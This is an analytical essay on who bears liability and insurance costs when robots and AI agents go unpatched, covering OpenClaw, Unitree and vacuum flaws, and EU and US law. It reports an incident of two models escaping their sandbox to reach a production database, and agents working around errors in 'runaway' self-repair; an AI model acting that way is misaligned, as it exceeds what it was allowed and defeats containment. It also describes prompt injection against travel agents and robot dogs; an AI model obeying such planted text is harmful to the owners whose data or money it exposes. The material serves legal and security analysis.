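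The policyholder's share of a loss also depends on whether the policy uses coinsurance or a sublimit. Under coinsurance, the policyholder bears a percentage of every loss. A sublimit caps what the insurer pays for one kind of loss. If a policy worth 1 million has a sublimit of 250,000, the insurer still pays a 100,000 loss in full, but with 75 per cent coinsurance it pays only 25,000. Policies can combine the two. Westchester's *Cyber Systemic Risk/Product Update* (2021), a guide for brokers from a company in the Chubb group, gives an example of a policy with 50 per cent coinsurance and a $500,000 sublimit. A $1 million loss costs the policyholder $500,000 and uses up the sublimit, leaving nothing for a second loss of that kind. The example concerns an attack on many companies at once, but Westchester uses the same method for neglected software.

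Other insurers are stricter. Light, Bloch and colleagues (2023), in *'A ticking time bomb'*, an Australian law firm's guide, found that policies commonly allowed 30 days to patch and could cut cover to 5 or 10 per cent of the maximum after a long delay. These terms apply even if the policyholder did not know about the flaw. *Why blanket exclusions for common vulnerabilities could harm cyber market* (Canadian Underwriter, 2025) reports that some British and Canadian insurers refused claims outright if a vulnerability with a severity score of 8 out of 10 stayed unpatched for 30 days.

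Tiago Henriques, an executive at the cyber insurer Coalition, told the magazine that attackers exploit only 1 to 2 per cent of published vulnerabilities, so under an exclusion that covers them all, companies lose cover for leaving harmless flaws unpatched. Coalition competes with the insurers it criticises, and in *Taking Responsibility in the Age of Non-Stop CVEs* it advertises that it does not use these exclusions. But an exclusion usually applies only when an attacker has exploited the flaw, so the unexploited flaws matter mainly because they distract companies from the dangerous ones.

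Coalition's data, as reported in HeroDevs' *Cyber Insurance and End-of-Life Software* (2026), support charging more for neglect. Its policyholders with unsupported software were three times as likely to suffer an incident, and those with an unresolved critical vulnerability were 33 per cent more likely to make a claim. Companies that leave old software running may be careless in other ways too, so patching alone might not remove the whole difference. HeroDevs, which sells support for old software, also points out that Chubb's wording is unclear about whether a policyholder starts in the mildest band or the harshest if a product has no patch because support has ended.

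Counting days is easier than applying the negligence standard, but it can produce a very different result. A hospital that waits 60 days for a maker to validate a patch may have acted carefully and still lose half its cover, if the policy treats the patch as available. A taxi company that ignores a flaw for 40 days while attackers exploit it worldwide may be plainly negligent but fully insured. Since attacks can now follow a patch within hours, a 45-day allowance is a poor guide to how quickly a careful owner should act. Under Chubb's wording, a company that cannot patch quickly should at least apply any mitigation the maker recommends, such as switching off a remote connection, because the terms penalise only companies that apply neither the patch nor the mitigation.

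### Promises about security

An insurer can also refuse to pay because the owner misstated its security measures. In July 2022 Travelers sued International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, to cancel the manufacturer's $1 million cyber policy. According to Reed Smith (2022), ICS had stated that it required multifactor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity at login, for email, remote access and its internal systems. Travelers alleged that ICS used it only to protect its firewall.

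In August the two companies agreed to treat the policy as void from the beginning, with no cover for past, present or future claims, Insurance Journal reported. The court therefore did not have to decide who was right. Voiding the policy is much worse for the policyholder than a coinsurance penalty, because it removes cover even for losses unrelated to the wrong answer.

The same could happen to an owner that says it installs critical patches within 30 days but does not. HeroDevs describes a policy from the insurer CNA whose application asked whether the company checked for patches weekly and installed them within 30 days. The policy excluded losses if the company failed to keep up the practices it had described. CNA's subsidiary Columbia Casualty relied on these terms against the hospital group Cottage Health in 2015, but the court dismissed the case because the policy required the parties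 to try mediation first.

Owners should tell insurers what they actually do, including the exceptions. If a delivery company patches most robots within 30 days but leaves 20 old ones unpatched, it is safer disclosing the 20 and paying a higher premium than answering yes when the insurer asks whether it patches its robots within 30 days.

An injured bystander should not lose compensation because an owner gave an insurer a false answer. In *Fidelidade* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a motor insurer cannot use a policyholder's false statements to avoid paying an injured third party. Voluntary insurance often gives bystanders no such protection, so a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot could go uncompensated if the owner's liability policy is void and the owner has no money.

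### AI exclusions

Insurers have also started to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, made available optional wording that lets them exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion for almost any use of AI, intended for policies such as those that protect directors and professional advisers.

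Whether Verisk's wording would affect the hacked car depends on the software involved. A program that only steers and brakes may not count as generative AI. If the attacker got in through a voice assistant that generates speech, the insurer could argue that the injury arose from generative AI, and the policyholder would reply that it arose from an ordinary security flaw. American courts often read "arising from" broadly, but they tend to interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer that wrote them.

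An exclusion in the maker's policy can also hurt the owner. In the main example the maker's final share is 96,000, but one attack could hijack 1,000 cars and raise that to 96 million. A small maker without insurance might go bankrupt, leaving each owner in the position shown in the last row of the table.

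## Finding out who can patch a robot or an AI agent

The calculations for the hijacked car assumed that the maker wrote one patch and the owner could install it. A robot or an AI agent has several parts that go out of date separately, and different people can update them. An owner may be responsible for one part and have no access to another, so a court has to know which part the attacker exploited before it can ask who was slow to patch it.

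### The parts of an AI agent

An agent that books travel has five parts. The model is the trained system that reads text and chooses the next action, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers produced by training. A program around the model sends it requests and carries out the chosen actions. Tools and data connections link the agent to a calendar, a browser or an airline's booking system. Stored credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, give the agent access to the owner's accounts. The program runs on a host computer with its own operating system.

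A hosted agent runs on the provider's servers. With a self-hosted commercial agent, the owner installs a company's program, which usually sends its requests to a model on that company's servers. Owners can also download a developer's published model weights and run everything themselves.

| Part | Hosted agent | Self-hosted commercial agent | Agent built on downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
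| Model | Provider | Provider, if the model runs on its servers | Developer can publish new weights, but only the owner can install them |
| Program that runs the model | Provider | Provider writes the fix, owner installs it or allows automatic updates | Volunteers, a company or the owner write the fix, owner installs it |
| Tools and data connections | Provider for its own tools, outside companies for theirs | Outside companies or the provider write the fix, owner often installs it | Tool developers write the fix, owner installs it |
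| Stored credentials | Owner or the service that issued them can cancel them | Owner or the issuing service | Owner or the issuing service |
| Host computer | Provider | Owner | Owner |

The owner of a hosted agent has nothing to install when the model or the program has a flaw. That owner can still be careless about the remaining parts, for instance by leaving the agent connected to a tool they know is unsafe. An owner who runs downloaded weights has to install any safer version the developer publishes, because the developer cannot change copies people already have.

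If an attacker has copied a credential such as an access token, patching the program does not stop the attacker from using it. The owner has to cancel the token and issue a new one. An owner who installed every update but kept using the stolen token could therefore still be partly to blame.

### OpenClaw

The best-documented example of owners running outdated agents is OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own computers and usually connect to a commercial model. The provider may update the model overnight while the installed copy of OpenClaw remains months out of date.

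OpenClaw launched in November 2025, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. On 29 January 2026 its developers released a version that fixed a flaw that could let an attacker take control of the agent through a malicious link. Outsiders first described the flaw publicly on 3 February, so the fix was available before most attackers could have known of it. Techzine reported that the same release fixed two other serious flaws, but that most of the installations researchers found were still running older versions.

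Several groups counted installations that anyone on the internet could reach. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) found 21,639 at the end of January. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the security company SecurityScorecard soon found 40,214 on 28,663 internet addresses and linked 549 of them to earlier breaches. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way to classify agents, cites reports of about 500,000 by late March.

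| Date in 2026 | Reachable installations | Known to be vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | No figure |
| About 9 February | 40,214 | 12,812 open to remote takeover |
| Late March | About 500,000 | More than 15,000 open to remote takeover by known methods |

SecurityScorecard also classed 63 per cent of the installations as vulnerable. That percentage probably includes other weaknesses, since 12,812 is less than half of either of the company's totals.

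Between February and late March, the share of installations open to takeover fell from about 32 per cent to 3 per cent, but the number open to takeover did not fall. If the counts are comparable, which is doubtful because different groups made them, the share fell mostly because new owners arrived with newer versions rather than because existing owners patched. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) found something similar among servers running Ollama, a program for using downloaded models. It tracked five flaws until February 2026 and attributed the improvement mainly to changes in the population of servers. Many owners seem never to update the copy they first install.

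Whether those owners were careless depends partly on OpenClaw's default settings, and sources disagree about what those were. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a new installation opened its control panel to every network unless the owner restricted it. Censys found that the panel was reachable only from the owner's computer by default. Much of the blame belongs to the developers if SiliconANGLE was right. If the default was as Censys described, the owner or someone else must have changed a setting, though not always knowingly. *ASTELD* attributes the exposure to configuration mistakes and cloud installations as well as deliberate choice. A court would need to examine which version and installation method each owner used.

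There were also far more fixes than a householder could follow. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April. Of these, 150 arrived in the second half of February, while developers were still merging patches for the previous 73. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) put the total at 602 by 15 May, which is nearly six a day. One release can fix many flaws, so owners did not have to install six updates a day, but for most of them the only realistic precautions were to update automatically or not run the agent.

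Investigators may struggle with these records too. For 130 of the 602 advisories, the researchers could not recover the code change that fixed the flaw. Without that change, an investigator reconstructing an attack may be unable to tell which release first included the fix.

### The parts of a robot

A robot usually has four pieces of software that need updates. Firmware is the low-level software that runs its circuit boards and motors. Other onboard software interprets camera images and plans movements. The owner often controls the robot through a phone app, and a cloud service on the maker's servers connects the app to the robot.

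| Part | Who can write the fix | Who installs it | What the owner can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Maker or a component supplier | Maker remotely, or owner | Isolate the robot or switch it off |
| Onboard software | Maker, or whoever wrote an added program | Maker remotely, or owner | Remove the program or stop using the feature |
| Phone app | Maker | App store automatically, or phone's owner | Stop using the app |
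| Cloud service | Maker | Maker | Disconnect the robot, if it works offline |

A flaw may involve more than one part of a system. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22179* (2026) describes a weakness in the Unitree Go2, a robot dog that ran programs from its phone app without properly checking them. Knowing that an attack began in the app would not show whether the maker should have fixed the app, the robot or both.

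### Unitree's two responses

Unitree, a Chinese company, makes some of the most widely studied walking robots. Its handling of two wireless flaws, one reported in 2025 and one in 2026, shows how much a maker's response affects what owners can do.

Researchers first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025 about a flaw that let someone within Bluetooth range take full control of several of its robot models. Unitree indicated on 20 July that a fix might take years, according to the timeline in *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), published by AHA!, a group of security researchers in Austin, Texas. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reported that the company stopped replying that month. The researchers published the flaw on 20 September. Nine days later, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. On 7 October, nearly five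 months after the first contact, AHA! confirmed that the recent updates did not fix the flaw.

An owner who had installed every available update was therefore still exposed. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to disable Bluetooth and keep the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network. He added that an owner would have to hack the robot to secure it properly. A university laboratory might be able to do that, but a court could hardly require it of an ordinary buyer.

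Unitree had also faced criticism that April over a backdoor, or hidden way in, found in an older robot dog. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), the company responded that its newer models were unaffected, which does little to help owners of the older model.

Unitree responded much better in 2026. Researcher Olivier Laflamme found another way to take control of its G1 EDU humanoid from nearby, which depended partly on a missing check in Unitree's cloud service. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company fixed the cloud service within about two months and paid Laflamme a reward. The fix blocked the attack he had demonstrated, and owners did not have to do anything.

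The flaws in the robot itself took longer to patch. When Laflamme published his work on 27 August, owners had no confirmed firmware version to install, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree released new firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked it. An owner could not have been at fault in August for not installing that firmware, but might be by November.

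Owners may also be unable to confirm that an update is genuine. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* describes a weakness that would let an outsider alter Unitree's update files in a way that the robot would still accept, although the attacker would also have to get the altered file onto the robot. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) found that someone with physical access to a Go2 could replace its software and leave the owner no way to verify it. A correct version number on the screen therefore gives a second-hand buyer only weak evidence that the robot hasn't been tampered with.

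Unitree's record does not prove that its competitors are safer. Mayoral-Vilches explained that researchers focus on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to get. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) compared six robot-dog platforms and found that their security varied widely. One had no published flaws, but also no published independent audit.

Other makers have left flaws open. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists three serious flaws in a robot dog that armed forces use, with no solution reported. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that a database launched by the Robotic Hacking Community on 2 December 2026 had confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 of 255 robot flaws (49.8 per cent), against 90 per cent for AI software. Some of the other 128 may have undocumented fixes,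 but these are of little use to owners who cannot find out about them.

### Vacuums that only the maker could fix

In two cases involving robot vacuums, the flaw was entirely in the maker's cloud service. In one, in February 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal was trying to steer his DJI Romo with a game controller when DJI's servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, including their cameras and microphones, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*.

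DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says that the company found the problem itself in late January and that its updates resolved it without any action by users. DroneXL (2026) reported that the first patch had not reached all of DJI's servers. A maker can therefore have the same trouble as an owner in confirming a fix, even on computers it controls.

SharkNinja took longer to address a similar flaw in its Shark vacuums. The researcher who found it reported it on 1 March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*. The company acknowledged the report on 12 March, promised a completion date by 10 July and missed it. By 21 July, about 20 weeks after the report and a day after the researcher published the flaw, the company had announced that it had fixed the problem.

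The researcher saw 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers in one region of the cloud service, and 673,816 of those devices answered a test message. He took control only of vacuums he had bought himself, so these figures measure possible exposure, not break-ins.

No owner could have installed a patch for either flaw, and most had no reason to disconnect a vacuum before the flaw was public. In Europe, the maker could not argue in its defense that installation was beyond its control. Because the makers controlled installation, they could protect every customer at once, including those who never read a notice. But this control also makes owners depend on the maker staying in business, as buyers of the Moxie robot learned when its maker closed.

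### Flaws without a complete patch

Some weaknesses remain even when every part is up to date. The most important is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads. For example, a hotel's web page might contain a hidden instruction telling the travel agent to send the traveller's details elsewhere. The model receives the owner's request and the web page as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell a command from material it should only read.

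Developers can train a model to ignore such instructions, filter what it reads and require the owner's approval for risky actions. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed but do not rule them out. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of working and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to eliminate the problem.

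Robots that read their surroundings have the same weakness. At a 2026 security conference in Taiwan, researchers from VicOne showed a robot dog that made a heart gesture when it saw a picture of a smiling woman. When they placed a flyer with printed words about combat in front of the picture, the dog raised its fists instead, according to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*. The demonstration shows that an attacker may not need a network connection, but VicOne sells robot security and arranged the test, so it does not establish how often this would work on a commercial robot.

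These attacks are also easy to underestimate from lists of published flaws. Only 11 of the 470 OpenClaw advisories (2.3 per cent) concerned the text that the model reads, but *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* points out that such attacks can operate above all the program's security rules. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) studied 162 posts by users and 180 reports of OpenClaw flaws. It grouped 543 suggestions for making the agent safer into seven strategies and recommends combining them because no single fix is enough.

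When no patch would have stopped an attack, a court should ask what the owner and the maker allowed the agent to do. Letting an agent read strangers' emails and also make bank transfers without approval is much riskier than letting it only draft replies. An altered road sign can mislead a self-driving car too, but strangers have many more chances to directly address an agent that reads email and web pages.

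### When an update changes what the agent does

A security patch for a car's radio link should not affect the steering, but a change to an AI agent's model can affect almost everything the agent does, because the same weights produce all its answers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users found the new version excessively flattering. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

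Even an update that improves security can cause problems for an owner. Suppose a company uses an agent to check invoices, and a new model is better at resisting hidden instructions but wrongly rejects one genuine invoice in 50. A company that processes 5,000 invoices a month would have 100 more to check by hand. It could reasonably test the new model on old invoices before switching, and perhaps limit the agent's access to payments during the tests.

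Providers often let business customers keep using an older version of a model while they test its successor. These customers control when they update, so they take on some responsibility for delay. Users of ordinary hosted agents usually cannot choose when to update and may not know that the model has changed. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, security updates should preferably be separate from new features, but this is harder to achieve with AI agents. A maker can issue a separate patch for the program around the model, but retraining the model to resist an attack may change its other behaviour.

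### Models with an end date

Unlike a car, which keeps its old software when support ends, a hosted model stops working on the day its provider retires it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised on its model deprecation page to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It gave a little over six months' notice for Claude Opus 3, from 30 June 2025 to 5 January 2026. OpenAI gave developers three months' notice for a preview version of GPT-4.5, from 14 April to 14 July 2025.

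Retiring a hosted model prevents owners from using it for ten years after it has been abandoned, as some supermarkets did with their refrigeration controllers. But it can also disable a machine that depends on the model. If a care robot uses a hosted model to understand requests for help, its maker has to test and install a replacement before the retirement date. Sixty days' notice may be much too short for a robot that needs new safety testing, even if it is enough for a chatbot. The provider sends the notice to its own customer, the robot's maker, so the robot's owner may never see it.

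Anthropic has also promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This promise does not keep the models available to customers, so an owner cannot rely on it to keep a robot working. Downloaded weights, by contrast, work for as long as the owner has a suitable computer, but the developer cannot withdraw them even if they turn out to have a dangerous flaw.

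### Agents that install their own updates

An agent with enough access to its host computer can look for updates and install them itself. In the earlier mower example, installation took 15 minutes of the householder's attention. An agent could reduce that to almost nothing, which would leave the owner little excuse for running outdated software.

But an attacker can misuse the power to install updates. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) explains that OpenClaw usually runs with the same permissions as its owner and can access its own code. On some computers it can update the system without a password, and so can an attacker who hijacks it. In theory, hidden instructions in a document could make the agent switch off its own protections.

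Agents can also damage a system while trying to repair it. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes "runaway" self-repair, in which an agent meets an error and keeps generating new commands to get around it, with no clear stopping point. It also warns about add-ons that fetch more code from the internet after installation. An agent that accepts such an add-on as a fix may install malicious code.

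The owner's job therefore changes from installing updates to supervising them. A careful owner would use a separate updating program that accepts only genuine files from the maker and does not read email or web pages. The owner would also keep a backup from before each update and check the installed version without relying on the agent, because a hijacked agent can report whatever the attacker wants. A delivery company could also try each update on five robots and require an employee's approval before installing it on the rest. Most householders will not do all this, so the maker should build as much of it as possible into the product.

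Delegation also makes it harder to establish what the owner knew. An agent might read a security notice and postpone the update because it would interrupt a booking. The owner never saw the notice, but had chosen to let the agent handle notices, much as a company leaves them to an employee. Liability rules would need to specify whether the agent's delay counts as the owner's. To apply them, a court would need a log that the agent cannot alter, showing whether the owner, the agent or an intruder postponed the update.

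## Choosing liability rules for robots and AI agents

Most liability rules assume that a company sold the product and that its owner can patch it. The owner of a hosted agent has nothing to patch, and a free, downloadable model may have no seller. Economists have studied the more general question of whose costs a rule should change so that more machines get patched.

Biczók, Romanosky and Liu argue in *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (2025) that software is less safe than other durable goods largely because its users bear most of the harm from its flaws. However, the best-known economic model of the problem suggests that requiring makers to pay for that harm often backfires.

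### August and Tunca's model

*Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security* (August and Tunca, 2011) models a maker and many users who value its software differently. When a patch comes out, each user compares the cost of testing and installing it with the loss they expect from an attack. Each unpatched user also raises the risk to the others, for instance because malware spreads between vulnerable machines. Users ignore that effect when they decide, so too few patch.

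In a simplified example with invented figures, installing a patch costs each robot owner €9. An unpatched robot's chance of being hijacked is 10 per cent multiplied by the share of robots left unpatched. Owners' losses from a hijacking are spread evenly between zero and €1,000. In equilibrium, owners who would lose less than €300 do not patch. They make up 30 per cent of owners, so an unpatched robot has a 3 per cent chance of being hijacked. An owner with €300 at stake therefore expects to lose €9 by not patching, the same as the cost of the patch.

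The table shows what happens if the maker pays part of the €9. The cost columns include the full €9 for every owner who patches, whoever pays it, and the last column adds €1,000 of harm to bystanders for each hijacking.

| Maker pays | Owners who do not patch | Average cost per owner | With harm to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 30% | €7.65 | €16.65 |
| €3 | 24% | €7.53 | €13.53 |
| €8 | 10% | €8.15 | €9.15 |
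| €9 | 0% | €9.00 | €9.00 |

If only owners' losses count, the maker should pay about a third of the cost of patching, because a larger subsidy persuades owners to patch even when they have little to lose. If bystanders' losses count too, free patching is the best of the four choices. August and Tunca's model covers losses to the software's users, so it suits office programs better than delivery robots.

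*A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, a short summary of the model, compares three policies, under which the maker compensates users for losses, pays their patching costs, or meets a government standard for secure development. The first policy covers only losses from zero-day attacks, which happen before a patch exists. The results below assume that the maker has time to improve its software in response to the policy.

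| Policy | Zero-day attacks are rare | Zero-day attacks are common |
|---|---|---|
| Maker pays losses | Can improve security and welfare | Ineffective |
| Maker pays patching costs | Paying the full cost can be the best level | Paying part helps if patching is cheap, but not if it is expensive |
| Security standard | Can beat both other policies | Paying part of patching costs works better, unless patching is too expensive |

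Holding software makers liable for losses works poorly because a maker can reduce its exposure by raising the price, so that fewer people use the software. Some makers would invest more in security, but the harm from reduced use often outweighs that benefit. Sharing patching costs, by contrast, changes what users do, and the summary suggests that makers share them by offering a discount to customers who agree to patch on time.

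The blog flyingpenguin, in *Who Should be Responsible for Software Security*, objects that the model treats security investment too narrowly. By analogy, patching a dam is pointless once water is pouring over the top, but a spillway built in advance still helps. The objection is a good one for robots because a mechanical speed limit or an emergency stop that works without software can reduce injuries from a flaw nobody has found. A safety standard can therefore be useful even when zero-day attacks are common.

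A rival model, *The effect of liability and patch release on software security* (2011), found that how well liability works depends heavily on how much losses differ between users. Patches that were cheap to install or develop improved welfare whether or not losses differed. In both models, therefore, reducing the cost of patching is often a safer policy than compensation alone. Neither model covered pedestrians, so these results don't show that an injured pedestrian should go uncompensated.

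### Sharing the cost or the damage

Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang (2008), in *Security Patch Management*, study one maker and one business customer. The maker chooses whether to release patches on a regular schedule or whenever a new flaw appears, and the customer chooses whether to install them on a regular schedule or whenever a new patch appears. Total losses are lowest when the customer installs patches on the same schedule as the maker releases them.

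When a maker and its customer each decide alone, they may release and install patches on different schedules. A maker might release patches monthly while a delivery company installs them quarterly, because each installation takes robots off the street. Attackers can then study fixes that the company will not install for weeks. In the model, sharing the cost of updating can align the two schedules. Making the maker share the cost of damage cannot do this by itself, probably because it doesn't make updating cheaper for the customer.

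For a fleet, the maker could share the cost of an update by sending technicians or lending spare robots while it is under way. The model applies less to householders, who rarely have an update schedule to coordinate.

### Assumptions that AI agents break

Both models assume that the customer decides whether to install a patch. The provider makes that decision for a hosted agent, so paying the customer to patch would achieve nothing. Owners of downloaded weights do decide for themselves, but if the developer didn't sell the weights, it has no price through which to recover the cost of liability.

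The models also assume that a patch closes a flaw. Prompt injection has no complete patch, so an agent that reads strangers' web pages faces a permanent risk much like a zero-day attack. If changing the agent's AI model to reduce that risk disrupts its other work, patching is also expensive. In August and Tunca's results, neither kind of liability works well when both conditions hold, which strengthens the case for limiting what an agent can do, for example by requiring approval for payments.

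An AI agent can install an update with almost no effort from its owner, but AI also finds more flaws to patch. According to Verizon figures cited in *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026), organisations in 2025 fully fixed 26 per cent of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median time to fully fix them rose from 32 days to 43, and the workload grew by 78 per cent. Teams closed the flaws they reached about as quickly as before, but they reached a smaller share.

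Sistany also points out that makers now know about many unfixed flaws, having recorded them and decided to ship anyway. A model that divides attacks by whether a patch existed would classify an attack through such a flaw as a zero-day attack, although the maker could have prevented it. Sistany proposes measuring the share of confirmed flaws that a maker fixes before each release. A maker could improve its score by searching less thoroughly, so it would also have to disclose what it had scanned and how.

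### The EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation

The EU's AI Act comes closest to an explicit maintenance duty for the owners of AI systems. Article 13 requires the maker of a high-risk system to provide instructions that state the system's expected lifetime and the maintenance it needs, including software updates. Article 26 requires the "deployer" to follow the instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if it may be dangerous. A deployer is anyone who uses the system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The term therefore covers a company that rents a hosted agent but not a householder who owns a robot.

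These duties do not apply yet. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. As of its October 2026 update, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the required standards. The policy August and Tunca prefer when there are few zero-day attacks therefore depends on standards that can take years to develop.

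The amending law also removed machinery from the products subject to the full high-risk rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a maker of AI-enabled machinery should not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The Commission will instead have to develop AI rules for machinery under the Machinery Regulation. Articles 13 and 26 will therefore not apply directly to most robots, including the mower and the delivery robot. They also will not apply to an agent that only books travel, because travel booking is not a listed high-risk use.

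The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires safety controls to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, and machines must be able to keep a record of safety software versions for five years after each upload. That record could help a court establish whether a robot had gone unpatched. But the regulation mainly covers makers and the safety of what they sell, so negligence law still determines how quickly an owner must patch.

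### Open source and financial losses

Article 2(2) of the Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity". Under the recitals, publishing such software on an open repository does not by itself make it commercial. The supply is commercial if the developer charges for the software, or supplies it in return for personal data and uses that data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility.

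A company that builds a volunteer's code into a robot is liable for defects in that code, while the volunteer is not. This gives the company good reason to check the code and pay for its upkeep. The victim has much less protection if the owner downloads the code and builds the robot at home, because there may be no commercial maker to hold liable.

Downloadable weights are harder to classify. Some licences restrict who may use a model or for what purpose, so the model may not count as free and open-source software. A large company may give weights away to attract customers to its paid services. A court could treat that as commercial activity, but the directive is unclear on this.

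Hosted software counts as a product under the directive, so a provider cannot avoid liability by arguing that it sold a service. A bigger problem for victims is that the directive covers injury, property damage and the loss of private data files, but not purely financial losses, which AI agents tend to cause. If an attacker makes an AI travel agent send €3,000 to a fake hotel, the owner has to rely on contract law, payment law or negligence.

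### Proposals to follow control

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission recommended strict liability for whoever operates a technology that can cause significant harm in public places, such as a delivery robot. The group distinguished a "frontend" operator, who decides when to use the machine, from a "backend" operator, who provides continuing support and defines its features. If a machine has both, the group recommended that strict liability fall on the one with more control over the risk.

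If liability falls on the party with more control over the robot, the maker could be liable for a delivery robot that receives instructions from the maker's servers all day, and the owner would be liable for a robot that the owner runs on downloaded software. This test fits the way responsibility for patching is now divided, but control can be hard to compare when the maker writes the updates and the owner chooses where the robot goes. Victims should not have to prove which party had more control before being paid, so makers and owners would need to be jointly liable or have a common insurer.

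In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to sue for negligence. If a claimant proved that the user of a high-risk system had ignored its instructions, a court could have presumed, under certain conditions, that this fault caused the system's harmful output. Missing an update could have counted as such a fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. National law therefore still determines what a claimant must prove against a careless owner.

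American lawmakers have concentrated on developers' defences. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule could matter even when there is no human attacker. Sistany describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which two models under test escaped their sandbox and reached the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had directed them to attack anything.

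AB 316 leaves other defences available, including causation and other people's fault. The maker of a hacked agent can still argue that the owner ignored a patch, and the owner can argue that the attack would have worked even with the patch.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law, for instance over a defective design or inadequate warnings. A deployer would be liable mainly if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. An owner who merely ignored a patch has done neither, so a victim would probably have to sue that owner under state negligence law. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

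### Five rules on four kinds of system

None of these laws directly states who should pay when an owner leaves a robot or an agent unpatched. Each of five possible rules would change part of the answer. The table applies them to a robot mower, a fleet of delivery robots, a hosted travel agent and a similar agent that its owner runs on downloaded weights.

| Rule | Robot mower | Delivery fleet | Hosted agent | Agent on downloaded weights |
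|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer pays first | Cover included in the price | Compulsory policy | Provider arranges cover | Owner needs a separate policy |
| Automatic updates by default | On, with a way to postpone | On, after a short trial | Already usual | On for the program, optional for the model |
| Support period, then shutdown or reduced function | Offline mowing only | No remote control, then retirement | Provider retires the model | Nobody can enforce it |
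| No charge for safety-critical fixes | Applies fully | Applies to finished fixes | Little effect | Little effect |
| Defence for prompt patching | Leave automatic updates on | Act on urgent notices and keep records | Secure accounts and tools | Update the program and limit its access |

### Insurer pays first

Under Britain's rule for self-driving cars, the insurer pays the victim and may recover the money from a careless owner. This rule would suit delivery fleets well because there are few operators, and a city can require proof of insurance before it lets their robots onto the pavement. An injured pedestrian would not have to work out whether the maker, the owner or a maintenance contractor was responsible for the missing patch.

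A separate insurance policy for each mower would be wasteful, because selling and administering it could cost more than the roughly €10 of harm an unpatched mower is expected to cause each year on the earlier figures. It would be cheaper to include the cover in the mower's price or in ordinary household insurance. The amount an insurer can recover from a careless householder should be capped, as it normally is at €5,000 for German motorists, so that nobody loses their home for ignoring one message.

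For a hosted agent, EU payment law offers a better precedent than motor insurance. A bank normally refunds an unauthorised payment first, and the customer bears at most €50 of the loss unless they were fraudulent or grossly negligent. A payment may not count as unauthorised, however, if the customer gave the agent permission to spend money and an attacker then misled it. Lawmakers could remove that doubt by treating such payments as unauthorised. An agent running on downloaded weights has no provider to arrange cover, and an insurer would find it hard to check how the owner had set it up.

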